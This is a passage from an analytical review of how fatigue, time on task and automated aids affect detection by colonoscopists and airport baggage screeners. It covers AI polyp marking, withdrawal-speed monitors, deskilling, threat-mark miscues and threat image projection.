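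A much larger study found no decline. Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting*, analysed 76,445 colonoscopies by 126 doctors at the American health care provider Kaiser Permanente. The odds of finding an adenoma were almost the same in the afternoon as in the morning (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03). They were also almost the same after the largest number of earlier procedures as in the first procedure of the day (0.99, 0.94 to 1.04). Adjusting for the complexity of the earlier procedures did not change the results.

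The average ADR in screening was 28.9%, so the lower ends of those intervals correspond to losses of only about 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) reports that ADR rose slightly, by 8–12% of its initial level, after a doctor's first screening colonoscopy of the day and then returned to that level. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors may need a procedure or two to warm up.

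*Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* also found that polyp detection was stable, even in evening sessions. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites a study of more than 100,000 screening colonoscopies in which doctors were somewhat more likely to find advanced polyps in the afternoon.

Different work schedules may explain much of the disagreement. In one study that Lei and colleagues describe, afternoon ADR was lower only when the same doctor had also worked in the morning, which suggests that hours worked matter rather than the time of day. Lu and colleagues cite hospitals where detection stayed level with three-hour shifts, 45 minutes for each colonoscopy, or six patients in four hours. The Kaiser Permanente doctors did a median of six procedures a day, whereas those in Lei's hospital in Chengdu averaged 12 in half a day.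 As in baggage screening, time on task may matter mainly when the workload is high, but nobody has tested this by randomly assigning doctors to light and heavy schedules.

### Marking and speed monitoring in Wuhan

Lu and colleagues combined two randomized trials from one hospital in Wuhan, China, with 1,780 patients in total. The trials tested two kinds of AI. The first draws a hollow blue box around suspected polyps on the screen.

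The second monitors how fast the doctor withdraws the camera. It compares successive video frames, which differ more when the camera moves quickly, and shows the speed on a dial. The pointer enters a red zone when the withdrawal is too fast, whether or not a polyp is nearby, so this is prompting rather than marking. The system also warns the doctor when the camera slips and leaves part of the lining unseen.

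A speed monitor can detect rushing that doesn't show up in the total withdrawal time. Lu and colleagues say that doctors tend to slow down near the end of a withdrawal to reach the standard time, even if they hurried earlier. In the second trial, frames above the speed limit made up 26% of the withdrawal without the monitor and 21% with it, but average withdrawal time was the same.

The first trial, in 2019, compared the speed monitor with unaided colonoscopy in 704 patients. The second, in 2020, randomly assigned 1,076 patients to one of four arms. Yao and colleagues report an ADR of 14.8% without AI, 21.3% with marking, 24.5% with the speed monitor and 30.6% with both.

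Lu and colleagues divided the procedures in each half-day into early and late. Early procedures ended before 11 am or between 1 pm and 3 pm. Late ones ended between 11 am and 1 pm or between 3 pm and 5 pm. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that doctors were more likely to find an adenoma in early procedures than in late ones. The ratios are adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

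| | Patients (early, late) | Early ADR | Late ADR | Odds ratio, early against late (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 357, 263 | 13.73% | 5.70% | 2.42 (1.31–4.47) |
| Any AI | 684, 476 | 22.95% | 22.06% | 0.96 (0.71–1.29) |
| Marking only | 166, 102 | 25.30% | 14.71% | 1.97 (0.93–4.17) |
| Speed monitor only | 349, 275 | 19.48% | 20.00% | 0.92 (0.60–1.39) |
| Both | 169, 99 | 27.81% | 35.35% | 0.63 (0.34–1.15) |

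(The paper's summary box gives the unaided result the wrong way round, with the higher rate in late sessions.)

If late patients were as likely to have adenomas as early ones, h fell by 58% without AI. The best estimates for mammography readers are much smaller, with losses of about 8–10% over a run of 200 cases. Withdrawal time does not explain the decline, since ADR also fell from 17.5% to 7.1% in unaided procedures with a withdrawal of at least six minutes.

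The hourly figures look like a vigilance decrement that a break interrupts, but they come from very few adenomas. Unaided ADR was 17.1% in the hour from 10 am, 3.0% in the hour from noon, and 8.7% and then 13.3% in the first two hours of the afternoon. It then fell to 4.5%, and to zero in the last hour. Doctors found adenomas in two of 67 patients in the hour from noon, two of 15 in the hour from 2 pm, and none of 54 in the hour from 4 pm.

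### Did the speed monitor help more than marking?

Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could eliminate the decline, but more than three-quarters of the patients in the combined AI group had the speed monitor, with or without marking. The marking-only arm supports the conclusion much less well. Its ADR fell by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points in the unaided group. The 10.6-point fall was not statistically significant, but the arm had only 268 patients, and the confidence interval ranges from a slight rise to a steep fall.

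Whether AI marking helps more early or late depends on how the benefit is measured. Marking multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.49 in early sessions and by 2.75 in late ones, so Lu and colleagues consider it more helpful late in the session. In percentage points, however, the gain was smaller late (9.0) than early (11.6).

In both calculations, comparing the marking-only patients with the pooled unaided group also partly compares the two trials. All the marking-only patients came from the second trial, but more than half the unaided patients came from the first, where unaided ADR was only about 7%. The trials also had largely different doctors, and those in the first had just one to three years' experience.

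Two other comparisons avoid this problem. One is between the speed-monitor arm and the unaided group, which drew almost the same share of their patients from each trial. The other is between marking alone and marking with the monitor, which both come entirely from the second trial. In both comparisons, detection held up better with the monitor.

The published odds ratios allow a rough estimate of how often chance alone would produce these differences. If the monitor had no effect on the decline, a difference as large as the first would occur about once in 90 times, and one as large as the second about once in 50. For marking alone compared with the monitor alone, it would be about once in 12.

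The monitor could plausibly do better than marking because marks can help only with polyps that appear on the screen. If tired doctors hurry past folds, they leave more polyps out of view, and only slowing down can fix that. Marks should help more if the doctor's attention lapses while a polyp is in view. Lopez Dominici and Wallace describe evidence that the quality of the view matters, from another AI system that measured how long the camera had a clear view of the lining. ADR was 36% when that time was at least 90 seconds and 20% when it was shorter.

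Even so, the Wuhan data are only a hint that prompting protects performance better than marking. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, so one or two striking differences are less surprising than they look. The researchers also divided the sessions into early and late for a secondary analysis, not as part of the original trials. And ADR rose by 7.5 points late in the session in the arm with both systems, which no theory of fatigue predicts. If chance can produce a rise that large, it can also produce much of the fall with marking alone, where doctors found adenomas in only 15 late patients.

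Patients seen late in the session were also about a year and a half younger on average. Fewer had come for routine screening (56% versus 64%), and more had come because a doctor was looking for the cause of a problem. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but could not adjust for any they had not measured.

Patients were assigned to AI at random, but not to a time of day, so comparisons between arms within the late sessions are more reliable than the change over time in any one arm. In late sessions, doctors found adenomas in 20% of patients with the monitor and 5.7% without AI. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so unaided doctors probably did miss many adenomas late in the session. But the doctors knew which arm each patient was in, and may have tried harder with a new system.

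A trial designed to compare declines would have to be much larger. At an ADR of around 40%, it would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two arms in how much ADR changed. The two arms with marking in Wuhan had 536 patients in total.

### Marking in other hospitals

In *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' first three procedures of the day with their fourth to seventh, using 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. Procedure order measures time on task better than time of day does. With AI marking, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) started about ten percentage points higher than without it, then fell to about the same level in the later procedures. The rate without marking stayed level.

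Huang and colleagues attribute this to alert fatigue, in which people who have seen many alerts respond to them less. Complacency could have the same result if doctors gradually searched less carefully for polyps that the system had not marked. Recordings of the procedures could distinguish the two, because alert fatigue should make doctors dismiss more correct marks late in the day, while complacency should make them miss more unmarked polyps.

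Huang and colleagues also cite withdrawal time as support. Each extra minute of withdrawal raised ADR by 21.6% early and 15.3% late without marking, and by 10.5% and 10.1% with marking. It is hard to see how this supports alert fatigue, since the benefit of an extra minute hardly changed from early to late in procedures with alerts.

The Montreal study followed a group of patients in ordinary practice, so those who had marking late in the day may have differed from those who had it early. The evidence that marking changed the decline is also weaker than the averages suggest, because chance would produce such a difference between the two groups' changes about one time in 15, based on the published confidence intervals.

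Two studies found no decline in detection with AI marking. In the Danish trial of 795 patients, four hospitals alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without. The adenoma detection rate was 12.5 percentage points higher with AI, and the gain was at least as large in the afternoon as in the morning. The rate did not decline without AI either, so AI had no decline to prevent. Lagström and colleagues suggest that this was because each room handled at most seven colonoscopies a day.

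Lei and colleagues analysed 484 colonoscopies, all with AI marking, and found almost the same ADR in the morning and afternoon. They concluded that marking could eliminate the effect of afternoon fatigue. But they had no unaided group, so they could not tell whether fatigue would have lowered the ADR without marking. Their figures are also uncertain enough to be consistent with an afternoon fall of nearly ten percentage points, about the same as in Montreal.

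| | Earlier and later periods | ADR without AI | ADR with marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Wuhan | First and second part of a half-day | 13.7%, then 5.7% | 25.3%, then 14.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, Montreal | Procedures 1–3 and 4–7 | 39.4%, then 40.9% | 49.9%, then 39.9% |
| Lagström and colleagues, Denmark | Before and after noon | 46.7%, then 46.3% | 57.7%, then 61.9% |
| Lei and colleagues, Chengdu | Morning and afternoon | No such group | 36%, then 35% |

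A smaller study, *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, reports results for individual doctors. Without AI, one doctor found polyps of any kind in 33.3% of patients in the morning and 28.5% in the afternoon, compared with 32.6% and 37.5% with AI. Each figure comes from about 50 procedures, and the differences between results with and without AI were not statistically significant.

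Workload does not explain the pattern in the table. The Chengdu doctors had the heaviest schedule but showed no visible decline, while in Montreal marking stopped helping after only three procedures. Chance and differences between patients probably account for part of the disagreement between the studies. On present evidence, marking does not reliably prevent a late decline, but in none of these studies did aided doctors do clearly worse than unaided ones late in the day.

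In a German trial in private practices, marking did not raise average ADR. If the Montreal pattern is real, the average gain from marking would depend partly on the schedule, because a hospital with long lists would do more of its procedures after the benefit had gone.

Where doctors look could help explain these results. GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial* (2026) summarises a multicentre randomized trial in which doctors received live feedback on how much they looked towards the edges of the screen. They found more adenomas and polyps without taking longer over the examination, which suggests that doctors miss some polyps because they concentrate on the middle of the image. This feedback is another form of prompting, but the trial did not test polyp marking. A similar study of marking could show whether doctors look less at the rest of the screen as a session goes on, as a theory of growing complacency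 would predict.

### When the AI is switched off

Using AI for months might also make doctors worse at searching without it. This loss of skill could lower detection in both early and late procedures. It would not be a vigilance decrement, because a break of a few minutes would not reverse it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that introduced AI polyp marking at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the AI.

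ADR fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Most had a lower ADR in the second period. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

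The median patient was three years younger after the change, which should lower ADR, but more of the patients were men, which should raise it. The effect remained after accounting for age and sex, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.69.

A comparison of two periods can't rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raises this objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). One possible change is a heavier workload. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, even with the first 100 at each centre excluded. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to relying on AI. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI.

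The loss also seems to have involved the less dangerous kinds of polyp. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient was almost the same in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063), and doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it. These numbers are too small to rule out that doctors missed something serious.

A Norwegian study did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI marking, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

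| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The marks helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using them. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors' unaided detection was about the same afterwards as before, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the marks. The marks made no significant difference to the experienced doctors at any stage.

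The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may account for much of the Polish loss. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval is also compatible with a loss of about five points. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, is more optimistic. Lenharo (2026) writes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and other fields, but for colonoscopy that claim rests heavily on one before-and-after comparison.

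If the Polish result is right, trials may also overstate how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain in ADR of 8.1 points from AI across 20 randomized trials. When the same doctors treat both groups of patients, using AI could make their unaided work worse, which would widen the difference between the groups. A drop of six points in the unaided group would account for most of the average gain.

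The steep decline without AI in Wuhan could have a similar explanation. Doctors there worked with and without AI during the same weeks, and those who had come to rely on it may have searched less carefully without it, especially when tired. Researchers could check this by comparing the decline from early to late patients examined without AI in such trials with the same doctors' decline before they had AI.

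## Automatic threat marks on baggage X-rays

Several colonoscopy studies compared early and late procedures with and without AI marks. Researchers have tested automatic marks on baggage X-rays in two experiments with a total of about 200 professional screeners, but they have mostly reported averages over a whole session. These averages show how screeners respond when a mark is wrong and when a threat has no mark, but both responses could change as a session goes on.

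### What the systems do

Explosives detection systems analyse the materials in a bag and draw a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Good machines that X-ray cabin bags from several angles find 75–90% of bombs and raise false alarms on 6–20% of bags, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022).

Automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) also look for weapons. Smiths Detection's product page *APIDS* lists guns, knives, scissors, axes, grenades, ammunition and blasting caps. In Bahic's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a manager at the company explains that a neural network recognises such objects by shape, while older algorithms identify explosives by density and atomic number.

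After an alarm, some airports let the screener study the framed object and dismiss the alarm if the object looks harmless. Others send every marked bag to a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives. In both cases, a screener normally looks at every image.

Alarm-only viewing is a form of pre-screening in which screeners see only the bags that the software flags. European rules from 2015 already let "auto clear software" analyse an image in place of a screener (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*). An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), allows this only on explosives detection equipment. Screeners must still view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine.

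The amendment sets three standards for APIDS. Daniel (2023), an industry author, explains that each standard requires better detection than the one before and a smaller share of random alarms, which send bags to a screener regardless of what the software finds. The eventual goal is for people to view only 15–20% of images.

In April 2026, Smiths Detection's system gained European certification under the first standard, including for alarm-only viewing (Bielby, *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, 2026). Certification permits alarm-only viewing but does not show that airports have adopted it. More than 50 scanners at Frankfurt Airport have used APIDS since January 2026, but Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes the software as help for staff, who make the final decisions. In June 2026, Canada's screening authority was testing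 alarm-only viewing at its own test facility and working with the regulator to arrange an airport trial (CATSA, *Beyond the Checkpoint*, 2026).

The effect on vigilance would depend partly on staffing. The Smiths scanner can process 850–900 trays an hour. If people viewed 15–20% of them, each lane would give them two or three images a minute, about half the median of 5.4 in the Australian airport records. An airport could keep one screener per lane, with fewer images to view, or have one screener cover two lanes. Since hit rates declined most at high task load, the second choice could cancel out any benefit.

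Weapons would also be more common among the images people saw. If the software flagged 90% of weapons and 20% of all bags, weapons would be 4.5 times as common.

### A red frame in the wrong place

An explosives detector can draw a frame around a harmless object in a bag that has a knife somewhere else. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) call this a miscue in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, and tested its effect on 112 screeners from an international airport. They analysed the results of 99, excluding those with unusually low detection or incomplete data.

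Each screener judged 534 colour images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Bombs appeared in 64 images, guns in 32 and knives in 32. To score a hit, the screener had to click on the threat itself. For every screener, the detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 mistakes, which the researchers distributed differently in three groups.

| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun | Wrong frames on bags with a knife | Bombs missed |
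|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10% |

The differences for bombs were not statistically significant, but screeners in both groups with miscues missed more knives than those in the group with only false alarms. The paper reports this difference as about 8%, though it shows the miss rates for knives and guns only in a graph. Guns are larger and vary less in shape than knives, and screeners missed significantly more of them only in the group with both kinds of mistake.

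The average probably understates how much a miscue harms an individual search, because many of the knives had no miscue. If the loss was eight percentage points in each group and came entirely from the miscued images, detection of miscued knives would have fallen by 16 points in the miscues-only group, where half the knives were miscued, and by 32 points in the mixed group, where a quarter were.

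Huegli and colleagues suggest that the mixed group did poorly because a frame around something harmless didn't always mean there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. In the miscues-only group it always did, so screeners may have learned to keep looking. Airports are more like the mixed group, except that nearly every wrong frame there is on a harmless bag, which gives screeners even less reason to keep looking.

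A miscue may also lead people to stop searching once they have checked the frame. Stopping early should shorten response times, but response times did not differ between the groups. Time spent judging the frame could have offset a shorter search, so the result doesn't rule out early stopping.

The paper recommends that screeners send every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search and still inspect its image for guns, knives and bombs. The advice to inspect the image is hard to reconcile with showing screeners only the images that set off an alarm. The detector alone would have found 75% of the bombs, while screeners using it found 90–93%. They must therefore have found at least 60% of the bombs it left unmarked, which they could not have done if they had seen only the images with alarms. APIDS might flag some of these bombs by their shape, but the experiment did not include it.

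### Bombs hidden in electronics

Huegli and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explosives detector helps more when images are harder to judge. They built every bomb, gun and knife into a notebook computer or another electrical device. One group of screeners viewed the devices in separate trays without automated help. A second group viewed them in trays with automated red frames on the images, and a third viewed them inside packed bags, also with red frames. The researchers tested 100 screeners and analysed the results of 98.

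Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb. The detector marked 12 of these and raised 34 false alarms. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's separate rates for marked and unmarked images.

| | Devices in trays, with frames | Devices in bags, with frames |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
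| All bombs found | about 54% | about 39% |
| False alarm rate | about 9% | about 4% |

The detector alone would have found 75% of the bombs, so screeners did much worse than if they had accepted its frames. When the devices were in trays, screeners found more bombs with the detector than without it. No unaided group screened devices in bags, so the study didn't measure how much the frames helped there. Screeners made poorer use of the frames when the images were harder.

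The researchers attribute the first row to a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore true alarms after seeing many false ones. They attribute the second to relying too much on the detector when it gives no alarm. A stricter criterion would produce both the apparent distrust and the apparent overreliance, because it makes people call more images clear, with or without a frame. The figures in the table give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 for trays and 1.5 for bags, while the criterion (c) rises from about 0.6 to 1.0. A general change in criterion should also have lowered hits for knives, but screeners found slightly more knives in bags than in trays.

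The miss rates of 60% and 82% are also weaker evidence of over-reliance than they appear. Screeners with frames found 54% of all the bombs and the unaided group found fewer, so the unaided group missed more than 46%. A miss rate of 60% on unmarked bombs may be no worse than the same screeners would have managed without frames. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, which may have been harder to find than the rest.

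Whatever the reason screeners dismissed the frames, the practical advice is to send every marked bag to a second search. If that had happened, the second search had found every bomb in the marked bags, and screeners had found the same share of unmarked bombs as before, about 85% of the bombs in trays and 80% of those in bags would have been caught. About one harmless bag in ten would have needed a second search. According to the 2025 paper, scanners based on computed tomography (CT) should reduce that to one in 20 or fewer.

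The 2023 amendment to European law similarly requires staff to screen a bag again by another method after an explosives alarm, except on equipment that airports installed before July 2023 and use without APIDS. After an APIDS alarm for a gun or knife, however, the screener may still decide from the image, so how screeners respond to marks still matters for these weapons.

### People and an aid that is right 93% of the time

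Even when most marks are right, people may combine them poorly with their own judgement. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley had people look for a knife in colour X-rays, alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid reported its result in words and did not mark the image. The researchers compared the results with several statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions.

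An ideal user adjusts how much evidence they need to call something a knife according to the aid's output. A faint trace in the image should be enough if the aid flags a knife, but the user should need strong evidence if it doesn't. How far to shift in each direction depends on the aid's reliability and on how common knives are.

The people in the experiment came closest to the least efficient model, in which a person accepts the aid's verdict half the time, at random, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose that half the bags contain a knife, that the person and the aid make their mistakes independently, and that the aid is right on 93% of both kinds of bag. For a person who finds 80% of knives alone with 10% false alarms, the models give these results:

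| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| Accepting the aid's verdict half the time | 86.5% | 8.5% | 89% |
| Always accepting the aid's verdict | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| Ideal combination | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The person in the second row does better than they would alone but worse than the aid alone. People could fit this model closely without deciding at random. Someone who follows the aid on difficult images and ignores it on easy ones could have a similar score, as could a group in which half the people always follow the aid and half never do.

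The pattern was similar in all three experiments, which varied when people saw the verdict, how certain they could be about the target, and how often knives appeared. Timing made more difference in Kunar's mammogram experiment, where volunteers missed fewer cancers if they first searched without marks. People used the aid much less effectively with X-rays than in earlier experiments with abstract signals. Laboratory results from simple displays may therefore overstate how well screeners would use an aid.

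Always following the aid would be a poor rule at an airport. If one bag in 1,000 contained a knife, an aid with the same error rates would raise about 75 alarms for every real knife it flagged. An ideal user would look at the images and reject nearly all of these alarms. Someone who learned to do this might easily reject the real one too, as the screeners did with many of the marked bombs in notebooks.

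### Adding degrees of confidence

An alarm could also show how sure the system is, which might help people decide when to trust it. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this at Tsinghua University in Beijing with simulated subway baggage. The experiment used data from only 18 graduate students, six at each reliability level (70%, 80% or 90%). Forbidden items appeared in 30% of the images, far more often than in real screening.

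Each participant judged 100 images in each of three formats. The simplest labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". The second added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain classifications. The third hid the images that the system classified as safe, much as alarm-only viewing does. A red rectangle also marked any item the system detected.

With the two-label format, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 at 70% reliability, 2.4 at 80% and 2.8 at 90%. The system alone would have scored 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56. With four labels, d′ was highest at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the system's 2.56. The difference between formats was statistically significant only at 90%.

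So adding detail to the verdict may harm performance when a system is already reliable, perhaps because people treat "Possible safe" as a reason to override a verdict that is usually right. But this finding comes from six people. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, even though such an experiment should measure whether people do worse than the system. Nobody worked without the system, so scores higher than the system's may simply reflect the participants' own ability.

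Zhou compared d′ only for the two formats in which people saw every image, because hiding some images changes the task. The format closest to alarm-only viewing therefore has trust ratings but no comparable detection result. Participants with the 90% reliable system rated this format highest, but those with the 70% reliable system found it unacceptable, knowing that it would hide about 30% of the forbidden items.

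The hidden-image format also differs from airport screening because forbidden items were so common. When the system was 90% reliable, 27 of every 34 images left on the screen contained a forbidden item. If such items appeared in one bag in 1,000, fewer than one in 100 of the images left by the same system would contain one. A person checking those images would still need to stay alert through a long run of false alarms.

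### What changes over an hour?

All the effects described so far are averages. The miscue experiment and the experiment with electronics each had two blocks of images separated by a ten-minute break, and Zhou's lasted about 45 minutes. The reported results don't show whether screeners in any of the three experiments dismissed more true marks, or missed more unmarked threats, towards the end.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Work design for airport security officers*, came closer to testing the effect of time. They asked 72 students to look for guns and knives in greyscale X-rays during a one-hour session. A third of the students took two five-minute breaks, a third took two ten-minute breaks, and the others could rest whenever they liked. Half the students also had an aid that they could turn off, set to indicate that a bag might contain a threat, or set to show exactly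 where the threat might be.

Performance did not differ between the three break schedules. This supports some flexibility in the European 20-minute rule, but detection could still have declined equally over the hour under all three. Every schedule allowed rest, so none tested the effect of an hour's uninterrupted work.

The aid did not improve detection either. Students who had it showed a "less positive response bias" than those without it. On the usual scale, where positive values indicate caution, this means they were more willing to report a threat. Students could switch the aid off, which may have limited its benefit. Kunar's volunteers similarly missed more cancers when they had to ask for the marks. With only about 12 students for each combination of schedule and aid, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

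Showing that marks relieve vigilance decline would be hard in an hour-long simulation, because professional screeners' performance may not decline in that time. Buser and colleagues found no decline over 60 minutes without an aid. Live screening at busy times is a better setting for testing this.

A simulation could still show whether marks cause a decline, and the miscue experiment may already have the data to test this. Each screener saw the images in a random order, so late images should have been no harder than early ones on average. With about 33 screeners in the miscues-only group and 16 miscued knives each, comparing the first and second halves of the blocks would probably reveal a loss of about 11 points or more on those knives, but would miss a smaller one.

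The overall hit rate would be a poor measure of such a change. The person in the example above accepts the 93% reliable aid's verdict half the time. If they grew tired and accepted every verdict by the end of the session, their hit rate would rise from 86.5% to 93%, and their false alarms would fall. But they would then find none of the knives that the aid missed, compared with 40% at the start.

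Eye movements could show this change more directly. In June 2025, the Swiss research centre CASRA described an experiment that tracked screeners' eyes with and without APIDS, including how long they looked at threats. It said it would share the findings once the analysis was complete, but they do not yet appear to be public. To test for a growing reliance on marks, the analysis would need to separate images from early and late in the session and include threats that the software had missed.

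## Planted targets, breaks and alertness alarms

Automatic marks cannot help with a threat the software misses. Planted targets, breaks and alertness alarms are meant to keep people searching well whether or not the software has marked anything. Most experiments on them used students and simple displays, and much less evidence comes from working screeners.

### Why planted targets should help

The idea of planting targets is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed similar suggestions for radar operators and industrial inspectors. The best-known modern version is threat image projection (TIP), which shows screeners fictional threats.

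Planting targets makes them more common, so people should demand less evidence before reporting one and should search for longer. Planted targets also come with feedback, and learning of a miss straight away may rouse someone whose mind has drifted, much as Mackworth's telephone call roused his observers. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, describe studies in which people detected more targets when they learned their results during a vigil, and kept some of that benefit after the feedback stopped.

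But feedback can also make people miss more rare targets. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on d′. The rise was about one standard deviation larger in experiments with feedback after every image than in those with none. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that an image was harmless, so people learn to expect no target. Feedback should therefore help most when people get it only on planted images.

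### Bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried this with simulated baggage X-rays. Volunteers judged 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. This work was interrupted by ten bursts of 40 extra images. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and volunteers received feedback during the bursts.

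The volunteers missed no more targets among the 1,000 images than in the bursts. Their criterion stayed low throughout, so false alarms also increased and d′ stayed about the same. Improving detection of just 20 targets took 400 extra images. The effect of a burst also wears off within a few dozen images, according to Chen and Howe. A baggage screener who views five bags a minute would reach that point in less than ten minutes.

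Two later studies tested bursts on professionals, one with cytologists who screen for cervical cancer and the other with newly trained airport screeners. In both, the criterion fell during the burst and stayed lower in the images that followed, and this time d′ improved as well. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the airport screeners judged five sets of images, of which only the fourth contained many threats. The benefit can outlast a burst, but a test with a single burst doesn't show whether repeated bursts would keep working through months of shifts.

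### Scattering the targets

Planted targets can also appear one at a time, as they do in TIP. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Some students had a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half containing a T, while others had 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a T. Hits on the ordinary displays rose by a similar amount in both groups.

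The paper attributes the gain to better discriminability because the false alarm rate did not change. But that rate was only about 1–2%, so the floor effect that affected older vigilance experiments could easily have hidden a lower criterion.

The later experiments are less encouraging for airports. When students looked for both Ts and Os, planted targets helped them most with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar-looking items, but did not make them inspect more items or change their criterion. A fourth experiment suggested that the greater number of targets mattered more than the feedback. In 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues had similarly found that putting water bottles in 44% of images did not help people find guns that appeared in 1%.

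If the same is true at a checkpoint, TIP should help screeners most with the kinds of threat in its image library. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 600 of the 1,000 fictional threats in each library were bombs, and at most a quarter were knives. TIP might do very little to help screeners find a homemade weapon unlike anything in the library.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. One person instead of two read each image, and readers spent the time saved on planted images, about five for every seven real ones. The participants were students who looked for blurred discs that imitated tumours. Compared with double reading, hits probably increased, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and the ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) was much the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.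 Only 14 people did the initial reading, but a 20% false alarm rate would be far too high for a programme that recalls about one woman in 25.

The students knew that many of the targets were planted, but their criterion for reporting a target still fell. So planted targets seem to have this effect without deceiving searchers.

### Fictional threats at the checkpoint

TIP uses far fewer planted targets than the successful experiments did.

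| | Real images with a target | All images with a target, including planted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) | 2% | 16% |
| Scattered letters (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*) | 10% | 25% |
| Simulated breast screening (Chen and Howe) | 4% | 44% |
| TIP at a European airport (Buser and colleagues) | Close to 0% | About 3% |

Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of images. TIP therefore raises target prevalence at a checkpoint only to a level at which volunteers in experiments still miss many targets. That may still be much better than the near-zero prevalence of real bombs, but few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%, so the size of the gain is unknown.

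There is little direct evidence that TIP helps screeners find real objects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions such a benefit only as a possibility. Buser and colleagues found that screeners with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the prohibited item in a covert test. TIP can therefore identify good screeners, but this result doesn't show whether it improves their performance.

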